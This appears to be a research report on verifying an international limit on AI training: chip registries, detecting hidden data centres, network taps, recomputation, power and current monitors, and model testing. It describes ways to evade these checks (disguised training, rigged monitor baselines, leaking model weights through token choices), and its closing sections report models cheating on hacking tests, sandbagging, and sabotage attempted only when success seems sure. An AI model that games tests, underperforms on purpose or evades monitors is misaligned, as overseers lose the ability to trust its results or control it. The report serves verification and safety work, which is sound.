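1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 10,000 of the 20 million chips on a world register were missing, about 6,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 80 were missing, it would take about 750,000 checks. Sampling can therefore detect large diversions with relatively few checks, but it is almost useless against small ones. It also can't detect chips that were never registered.

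### Registering new chips at the factory

New chips are much easier to control than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a declared site. Some of these factories also make phone processors, but AI chips are easy to distinguish because they have far more fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

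Factory monitoring has a precedent in arms control. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production steps directly and halting any factory where this is impossible.

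After delivery, a chip could help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

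The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then reply in its place. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how well today's chips protect these keys against a determined state. A chip with no internet connection can't reply at all, so the agency would need to count any chip that doesn't reply as missing until an inspector has seen it.

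Factory registration becomes more valuable over time, because a hidden stockpile can't grow if every new chip is registered, and its existing chips wear out within several years. However, training methods probably improve faster than the chips wear out. Even if half of a hidden stockpile failed within four years, and training methods improved threefold each year, each surviving chip would be 81 times as useful.

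The approach also depends on chipmaking staying concentrated among a few producers. China is building its own supply chain so that it no longer depends on them, and an agreement that left out China's factories would have a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and likely to remain so in the coming years.

### Looking for undeclared sites from outside

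Satellite analysts identify a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, but the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Thermal images also help, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night.

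Cooling equipment does not give away a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four small sites are weak evidence, and the estimate based on them assumes that nobody was trying to hide anything. Intelligence agencies may find more sites with sharper images and more staff, but a state that disguised its site could make the detection rate lower than the test suggests.

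Satellites detect power and heat, so more chips escape notice as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could do the work of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks. A limit set in megawatts would have to fall each year to keep pace with the hardware.

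Electricity records have a similar range but different limitations. A data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. Analysts need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

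False alarms limit these methods as much as missed sites do. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training. Suppose a country has 600 sites that each draw a steady load of about 10 MW, and one is a secret AI centre. If analysts wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will have about 30 false alarms. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspecting every flagged site could take a year and a half.

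Other sensors can help once a site is under suspicion. Aircraft take much sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Instruments that pick up vibration, sound or radio emissions can confirm that machinery is running underground, but somebody has to place them nearby, and insulation can weaken the signal. A more exotic possibility is an underwater data centre, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether anyone could build one at the scale of frontier training. Only a few companies have experience with them, as Baker and colleagues point out, so a state that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the project.

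### Whistleblowers, intelligence and challenge inspections

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 26% for a team of 30.

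In practice the chances are not independent. A state would choose loyal people, watch them and punish leaks, so the true figure could be far lower. Automation lowers the figure further, because a developer that hands more of its research to AI systems needs fewer people who could report it. Builders, electricians and suppliers would still know that the site exists, though not necessarily what it is for.

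Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make employees more likely to reveal violations. Employees could read in confidence what their employer has told the agency, so they would know if it was false. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would give each employee a chance to speak without having to ask for one. Interviewers could also ask several people the same questions and look for contradictions. Scher and colleagues also suggest asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Cash rewards might bring in more reports, but some governments would see them as paying people to betray their country.

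National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and trace payments, since a secret project has to pay for chips, construction and power. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence rather than through its own work. But outsiders have trouble judging such evidence, because an intelligence agency that wants to protect a source will say little about how it knows, and rivals may suspect it of inventing the claim. Small states without such services would have to rely on the great powers to watch each other.

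A tip or a suspicious image becomes strong evidence only when inspectors visit the site, which requires a legal right to enter. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to hold a challenge inspection, and officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Server racks and their cooling are unmistakable from inside, so inspectors rarely fail to identify a data centre once they enter it. Most errors come from choosing the wrong building to inspect.

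Scher and colleagues rated how much each method would help one state check another, by the number of H100-equivalents on the site:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | None | None |
| Electricity monitoring | High | High | None | None | None |
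| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |

These judgements come from people who favour the agreement, and they look optimistic for the smallest clusters. Two or three people could run a cluster of 16 chips, which leaves few potential whistleblowers, and a small purchase is harder to find in sales records than a large one.

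### What is ready now

The main surveys mostly agree on the order in which methods could start. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Physical inspections, analysis of customs data and rough power monitoring can begin now. A chip registry and software location checks need engineering work but no new science. Secure meters inside the chips that count operations are still being researched. One estimate is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

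Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the registry, which they think governments could set up in less than a year. They think satellite searches and human and financial intelligence could also be ready in that time, but expect location checks to take two to four years. Their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of them.

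The surveys differ more over satellites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. They rely more on tracking chips from factory to destruction, and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart also advise tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Their reasoning seems right for a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP, where the relevant sites are too small to spot. For a limit of 10²⁶, satellites would still be useful for some years.

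None of these ratings comes from a full trial. A government could run one fairly cheaply by hiding a few clusters of different sizes on its own territory and asking an independent team to find them. The results would give the agency a detection rate, which it needs to judge how strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that there are no hidden clusters.

### Chips sold before the agreement

Nobody has kept a central register of the millions of AI chips already in use, and the chips have no secure way to transmit their location. Investigators would have to trace them through sales records, which get less reliable each time a chip is resold. Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners to come forward. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep ownership and house them in a monitored centre with cheap electricity. It would also buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs. Police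 could pose as buyers to catch illegal traders.

Such offers appeal to companies and universities that want to stay within the law, but they don't help the agency find chips that a government is hiding, which is what rival states worry about most. To detect those, the agency can only compare the number of chips produced with the number declared, and use whatever information intelligence services and whistleblowers provide.

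Software updates could add location reporting to some existing chips. But owners can refuse an update, so governments might bundle it with security fixes that owners need. Even then, a state that possessed the chips could probably defeat the location reporting.

### Smuggled chips

American export rules bar the sale of the best AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Belfield, whom Ansari cites, reports that the diversion is small by most assessments. Both can be right, because chips too few to affect the market much can still supply far more computing power than a training limit would allow. Even 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

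Customs data can expose some of this trade. If a country suddenly imports far more chips than its data centres could use, for example, it may be passing them on. Analysts then know which country to investigate, but the records rarely show which warehouse holds the chips.

An agreement would also be awkward for China, which would have to declare chips that American law bars it from having. The agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date. Without one, owners would have a strong reason to keep their chips off the register, though the American government might dislike rewarding smugglers.

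### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train frontier models in one data centre or a few, because the chips must exchange enormous amounts of data. Researchers have been reducing the amount required. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one project the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this approach can work for the largest models.

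Scher and Thiergart consider a project with 100,000 chips divided equally among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect it reliably. If the split made training take 30% longer, the project would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 38 days instead of 29. A state that wanted the result badly enough could easily accept that delay.

The split across 20 sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 10% chance of being found, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% per site, that would fall to only 33%. Finding one site would prove that the state had lied and give inspectors people and records to follow up, though it would not reveal the other sites.

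The usual answer is to count chips instead of buildings. A shortfall of 100,000 chips in the sales records is just as visible whether they went to one address or 20. The MIRI draft also bars owners from linking small unmonitored groups of chips into a larger cluster. Neither measure helps much if developers learn to train strong models on ordinary gaming hardware, which most proposals exclude because millions of households own it.

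A cloud customer can also hide a large job without secret hardware by dividing it among several providers, so that each sees only a harmless part. One analysis cited by Ansari showed that a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. To detect this, providers would have to check who their customers are and share what they find, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

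### Military sites

Armed forces and intelligence services have their own large computing centres and will resist foreign visitors. Some also have power supplies that don't appear in utility records. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive bases, because that makes every later check harder.

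For existing data centres, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. At a minimum, inspectors could count the chips going in and out at the gates, without seeing the rooms where they run. Suppliers' records would provide a second count. If the two counts differed, the agency would have grounds to ask for more access.

Counting chips at the gate works only for those that arrive after monitoring begins. For chips already inside, the agency would have to accept the military's own figure or negotiate a supervised count. Other states may object that the armed forces with the most to hide get the lightest checks. A government could avoid much of this dispute by moving its AI chips to an ordinary declared site, but it would have to trust that site with work it now keeps secret.

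## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Once a site is on the register, the agency knows where its chips are but not what they are computing. A hall of 100,000 chips looks much the same to a visitor whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The owner could show what the chips are doing by handing over its code, its customers' data and its model weights, but no company wants to do that, and few governments would let it do so for a rival country's inspectors. The agency therefore has to check the owner's account without seeing most of this material, and the owner has to be sure that the monitoring equipment is not also being used to spy on it.

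Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of what a prover might have to show:

- The chips are running only inference, with no training.
- The model on them is a particular one that has passed certain evaluations.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* adds that the verifier may want proof that testers examined the real model and not a decoy.

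A physical restriction could help prove the inference-only claim. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast links within the group but only a very slow link to everything else. Answers to customers are short texts that fit through the slow link, whereas training a model with 200 billion weights across many such groups would normally mean repeatedly exchanging corrections to every weight, about 400 gigabytes each time at two bytes per weight. Inspectors would need to see the cables but none of the code. However, training methods that need little communication weaken this restriction, and 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in seven or eight months. To verify the other two claims, inspectors have to check the computation itself.

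### One full check, step by step

The procedure relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a public formula produces from files of any size. Changing a single letter of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore hold the hash of a secret document without being able to read the document, and later confirm that the prover has produced the original.

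Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Combined with recomputation, which means running a sample of the declared work again, a full check would go like this:

1. The prover declares which models, code and data it will use, and gives the verifier a hash of each model's weights.
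2. Inspectors confirm that the cluster's only connections to the outside are a known set of cables.
3. A network tap on each cable hashes the content of every message and sends the verifier the hashes, but not the messages.
4. The prover stores the messages themselves and logs how its chips produced each result, including the model version and the random numbers involved.
5. After the work is done, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must send the matching data to a separate, secure cluster, where a missing or altered file shows up at once.
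6. The secure cluster repeats the computation and compares the results. The verifier learns only whether they match.
7. If they do not, the verifier investigates.

The order of the steps matters because a prover that knew in advance which entries the verifier would pick could compute those honestly and fake the rest.

A mismatch may come from a faulty chip or a clerical error. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

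The tap has to satisfy both the verifier and the prover, who distrust each other. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends. The prover can recompute the hashes and check that the processor sends nothing else out of the building.

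The prover might also try to smuggle information out in the addressing fields of a message or in the timing of messages. The gateway therefore releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free fields with random numbers. If one side chose those numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side's machine first commits to a number, both then reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

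Getting both sides to trust the secure cluster is harder. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the machines in an inner room, while the prover guards the outer room, searches people as they leave and limits the data going out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side provide machines that it alone trusts, and that the two sides cross-check the results. Either way, an exact comparison usually needs the type of chip the prover used. Imitating an AI chip in software takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed.

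### How many entries to check

The formula for catching missing chips also applies to false log entries. If a share f of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. The total number of entries makes no difference, so a log of a billion entries needs no more checks than a log of a million with the same share of false ones.

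The share of false entries that matters depends on the size of the site. Suppose each log entry represents the same amount of computing. At a site with 10,000 chips, falsifying 1% of entries could hide the work of 100 chips, which would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same hidden work would take up only 0.1% of the log, so the verifier would have to check ten times as many entries to have the same chance of finding a false one. It can spread these checks over time, because a cheat has to escape detection in every audit. A verifier that makes 300 checks a month has a 97% chance of detecting false entries at the 0.1% level within a year.

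These figures assume that recomputation exposes every false entry it examines. If a false entry passes the test half the time, f in the formula halves, and 300 checks have only a 78% chance of catching a 1% fraud.

### Why the log has to be complete

Sampling cannot detect work that the prover leaves out of the log. Suppose a company trains a forbidden model at night and never records the work. Every entry in the log is then true, so f is zero, and the verifier would not catch the company by checking 300 entries or even all of them. Most of the technical difficulty lies in making sure the log is complete.

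The taps help because the verifier already holds a hash of every message that crossed the boundary, so the prover can't later drop a message from its records. They also make it hard to take the results of secret training out of the building, though they don't stop the training itself. The difficulty depends on how exactly the secure cluster can reproduce the model's answers. Chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition, and this sometimes changes the next word of an answer. A verifier has to tolerate such differences, so a prover can encode a secret by choosing among the tolerated words.

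Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In their worst case, the prover controls every answer from a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. The leak is then 40 megabits per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. That is still far too fast, although without recomputation each token could carry up to 17 bits and the model could be leaked in about 20 minutes. The remedy is to make the chips' results exactly repeatable, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has done in a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

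Faked hardware failures could still carry a signal, but only about a thousand bits a day at normal failure rates. Sending a terabyte would take some 20 million years, so the gateway could stop the theft of a model. But a page of text would take about two weeks, so a hidden model could still pass on a short and dangerous answer.

The verifier can also test completeness by accounting for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm work that needed 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. At this rate, a prover that used all the unexplained time could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks, despite having accounted for 96% of its capacity. The prover could also pad its account, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice. To catch this, Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate entries and for code whose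 results nobody uses.

To see hidden training as it happens, the verifier would need taps inside the building, on the links between chips. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the internal optical links about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the boundary taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Internal traffic is so heavy that a single tap on a server could fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so these taps would record only random samples. Many of the shortest links are copper, which passive splitters can't split, so tapping them would need new hardware from the manufacturers.

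### Faking a training run

To check training, the verifier asks for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. It picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the second one. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cheat this test.

A prover could join the beginning of a harmless run to the end of a forbidden one. Only one interval would then be false, and random sampling would probably miss it, so the verifier has to run a test that needs little compute on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A prover could also craft the training data so that an honest-looking run ends at weights it had prepared earlier. The main defence is to make the prover start from random weights and use the data in an order it could not choose. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement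 learning in which the model generates its own data during training, and this defence does not work there.

Malicious code is harder to detect because recomputation reproduces its results. A program might appear to train a model while copying in finished weights hidden among the data, and the secure cluster would get the same result. An inference program might switch to a safer model whenever a question sounds like a safety test. The verifier therefore has to examine the code as well as run it. Researchers have done only limited testing of the known defences.

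The basic method works in a less adversarial setting. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model they are not allowed to see. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and the company gives the customer hashes of the state at the edges of each block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected area of the company's own processor repeats them. Training slowed only a little. But the system relies on that protected area being secure, which is reasonable to assume when the operator is a cloud company that might cut corners, but not when it is a state with its own chip laboratories.

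Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative. They show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but they are still far too slow for this job. Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds as much as 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about five days.

### Measuring power and current

Electrical measurements give the verifier evidence that does not pass through the prover's software. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, so its power use tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm in whole-site meter readings taken at least twice a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

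They also tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work in each step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. A prover might accept that increase, but it would then have to hide two to four times as much computing.

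Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation can be hidden, and that the limit becomes much tighter when the verifier can also rerun the declared work.

A sensor on each chip picks up far more detail than a meter for the whole building. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Software trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in those examples. It was less reliable against unfamiliar disguises. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for a diluted form of training that changes only a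 small part of the model, but a further test that looks for each update to the weights raised it to at least 98%.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (24 November 2026), Kimpson clamped a coil around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran inference or trained a small model with 168 million weights. The detection software needed no examples of cheating. It learned only the current pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once.

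The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. On the test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 episodes, some only five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate was measured mostly on idle time. Only about half an hour of the declared work was inference, which on its own is too little data to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 monitored chips, so an agency would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of following up each alarm. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless, such as a weather simulation.

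The larger weakness is the reference recording of permitted work, because inspectors have to make it on the prover's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor sounded an alarm during almost all idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Sabotage was harder to notice. The monitor sets its alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of declared work, and adding 90 seconds of training to that recording made it miss the best-hidden training entirely. It still flagged ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple test with a known training run. Inspectors would have to witness the recording, repeat it on several days, and test the monitor with examples that closely resemble permitted work.

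Kimpson's experiment covered one chip and one small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. It also left out the diluted training that had caused trouble for Gargiulo's software. A large provider that runs dozens of models under changing loads would need a much longer reference, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

### Features built into the chips

The chips themselves could provide more precise evidence than any outside sensor, and some already have part of what this requires. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how a chip can prove to outsiders that it is genuine, that it has the latest security updates, and which program is running inside a protected area. Baker and colleagues propose extending this so that a chip could also sign certificates showing that particular code and data produced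 a given model, or that a given model wrote a certain answer. The verifier would then no longer have to infer this from traffic or current.

The verifier would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors might depend on certificates from Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors on certificates from Nvidia's. Each side could suspect that the other's government had arranged a hidden flaw. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design. But a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

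Even chips without deliberate flaws have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but not those in the circuits.

If existing chips turned out to be too weak, replacing them would take years. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. At that pace, replacing the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would take five years and, at $30,000 each, cost about $600 billion. Production has since grown quickly, but even at three times that pace, replacement would take about 20 months, during which the industry could add no new capacity. The secure chips would first have to be designed, which could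 take up to four years.

Putting a secure processor beside each existing chip would be quicker. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

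### Six layers of evidence

Taps, sensors and chip features each have gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend using several approaches together. They describe six "layers", any one of which, once fully developed, could in principle handle everything from checking declared work to finding undeclared sites.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Still to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most direct view of the computation | Untrusted makers, and flaws that nobody can repair | Open and well-tested designs, ways to compare a chip with its design, adoption by chip makers |
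| Network taps | Work with existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Taps, software to analyse the traffic, secure clusters |
| Power and other physical sensors | Work with existing chips | Imprecise | Sensors, tamper-proof cases, models of expected power use, tests for faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and ready to start | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Little new technology |
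| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in arms control | Some people lie well | Little new technology |
| National intelligence | Needs no cooperation from the prover | Outsiders can't easily check the evidence | Little new technology |

Combining layers makes cheating harder because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues also point out that the layers protect each other. Rigging a chip or bypassing a tap takes engineers, any of whom might talk. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many people at the company would normally learn of a change to an existing design.

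But the layers are not fully independent. A state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work at once. Taps and sensors both depend on the building's physical security, so a state that could secretly bring in equipment might get around both. The combined chance of a miss would then be well above 3%.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, few or no researchers were working on most of the open problems. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Ten million dollars would buy about 330 H100s. Verifiers would also need a lot of equipment, since precise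 checks could require a sensor or a tap for every chip. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Interest has grown since then. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Two companies are already testing parts of such a system on real hardware.

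Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of the recomputation procedure on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers even when rounding differences prevent an exact match. Amodo is also working on wiping a cluster's memory. A verifier could fill the memory with random data and ask for all of it back. If the chips returned it, they would have had no room for a hidden model. In its account of the pilot, Amodo doesn't mention any outside team trying to defeat the system.

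Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting verification equipment to servers inside a European research cluster. The institute that hosts the cluster runs a red team, which tries to cheat the system. The red team has government funding and decides what to test. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company does not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. This arrangement addresses a conflict of interest, because a company that hopes to sell verification equipment has little reason to look hard for its flaws.

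The first set-up has two servers with eight H100s each, and the red team will attack it on three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. Tests on sixteen chips can show whether someone can fool a tap or forge a record, but not whether inspectors could seal off a building with 100,000 chips, thousands of cables and its own maintenance staff. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is at an even earlier stage. They had not built one when they published the design in June 2026, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Commercial equipment already reaches such speeds for similar tasks, including at the German stock exchange, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

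## Testing a model against a red line

Inspectors can confirm which model ran on a set of chips, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous. Suppose the red line forbids AI systems that can carry out a major cyberattack on their own. Testers can't try this on a real bank, so they build imitation company networks, each with a protected file that the model has to reach. The networks should run different software, because a model may know one kind well and another badly. The testers also need to keep the networks secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers or train it to fail.

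Next, the testers need a version of the model without refusal training or filters, and a hash of its weights to compare with the hash the developer gave the data-centre inspectors. If the developer removed the refusals by further training, the two hashes will differ, and the testers will need evidence that one model came from the other.

Elicitation usually takes the most work. The testers try different instructions, give the model hacking tools, and let it run for longer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the compute limit per attempt changed how capable models appeared and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance. The number of attempts also matters, because a patient attacker can try 100 times, and a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

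Models often cheat on tests. Kouremetis (2026) audited the records of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. The other passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. An unaudited score would have overstated the models' skill by more than half. But breaking into the test system is also a hacking skill, so testers should record those runs separately instead of discarding them.

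The testers then compare the score with the warning threshold. Say the threshold is a 5% success rate and the model succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%. The 95% upper bound on its true rate is nearly 6%, so they can't yet report that it is below the threshold. If they double the attempts and see 12 successes in 400, the upper bound falls to 4.9% and the model just passes. With 20 successes in 200, the lower bound would be above 5%, so the model would have reached the threshold. The rules need a default for results where the threshold lies between the two bounds, or a developer could benefit from a test too small to give a clear result.

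A pass or fail result alone does not show most of these choices. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) ask testers to document the version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria, and the assumptions that link the result to a risk. With that information, a second team could repeat the test and check whether the result depended on who ran it.

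### Ability and conduct

The cyberattack test measures ability. Other red lines, such as those on deception and power-seeking, also concern what a model does when nobody has asked it to cross them.

Ability tests and conduct tests need nearly opposite set-ups. In an ability test, the testers remove the safeguards, ask for the dangerous act directly and help the model as much as they can. In a conduct test, they use the version that customers or staff will use, give it an ordinary job in which breaking a rule would help, and count how often it breaks the rule. If they hinted that they wanted the rule broken, the test would show only whether the model follows hints, not whether it breaks rules on its own.

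A model's conduct also depends on its ability. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A clean record from a model too weak to succeed at sabotage is therefore little evidence of how a stronger successor will behave.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model can also fail despite having the ability, because of a bad prompt, a missing tool or too little time, or because it failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Casper and Mindermann therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do. UK AISI said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

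The same review describes a seemingly opposite argument by Righetti: a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Both views can be right because they concern different tests. Righetti's test is easier than the forbidden act, so failing it is informative as long as the model really tried. When the test is the forbidden act itself, performed on an imitation network, a pass shows that the model can do it. An agency could use easy tests to clear weak models with little effort and save the realistic tests for models that pass.

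Testers have several ways to make a failure more informative, all of which cost something:

| Practice | Error it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a version without refusals or filters | Mistaking refusal for inability | The testers hold the most dangerous version and have to guard it |
| More attempts and more computing for each | Stopping before the model would have succeeded | A bill that grows with every extra attempt |
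| Better tools and software around the model | Missing skills that a plain set-up doesn't bring out | Expert engineering, repeated for new models |
| Extra training, or small changes to the weights | Missing abilities that the model hides | Deep access, which developers are reluctant to give |
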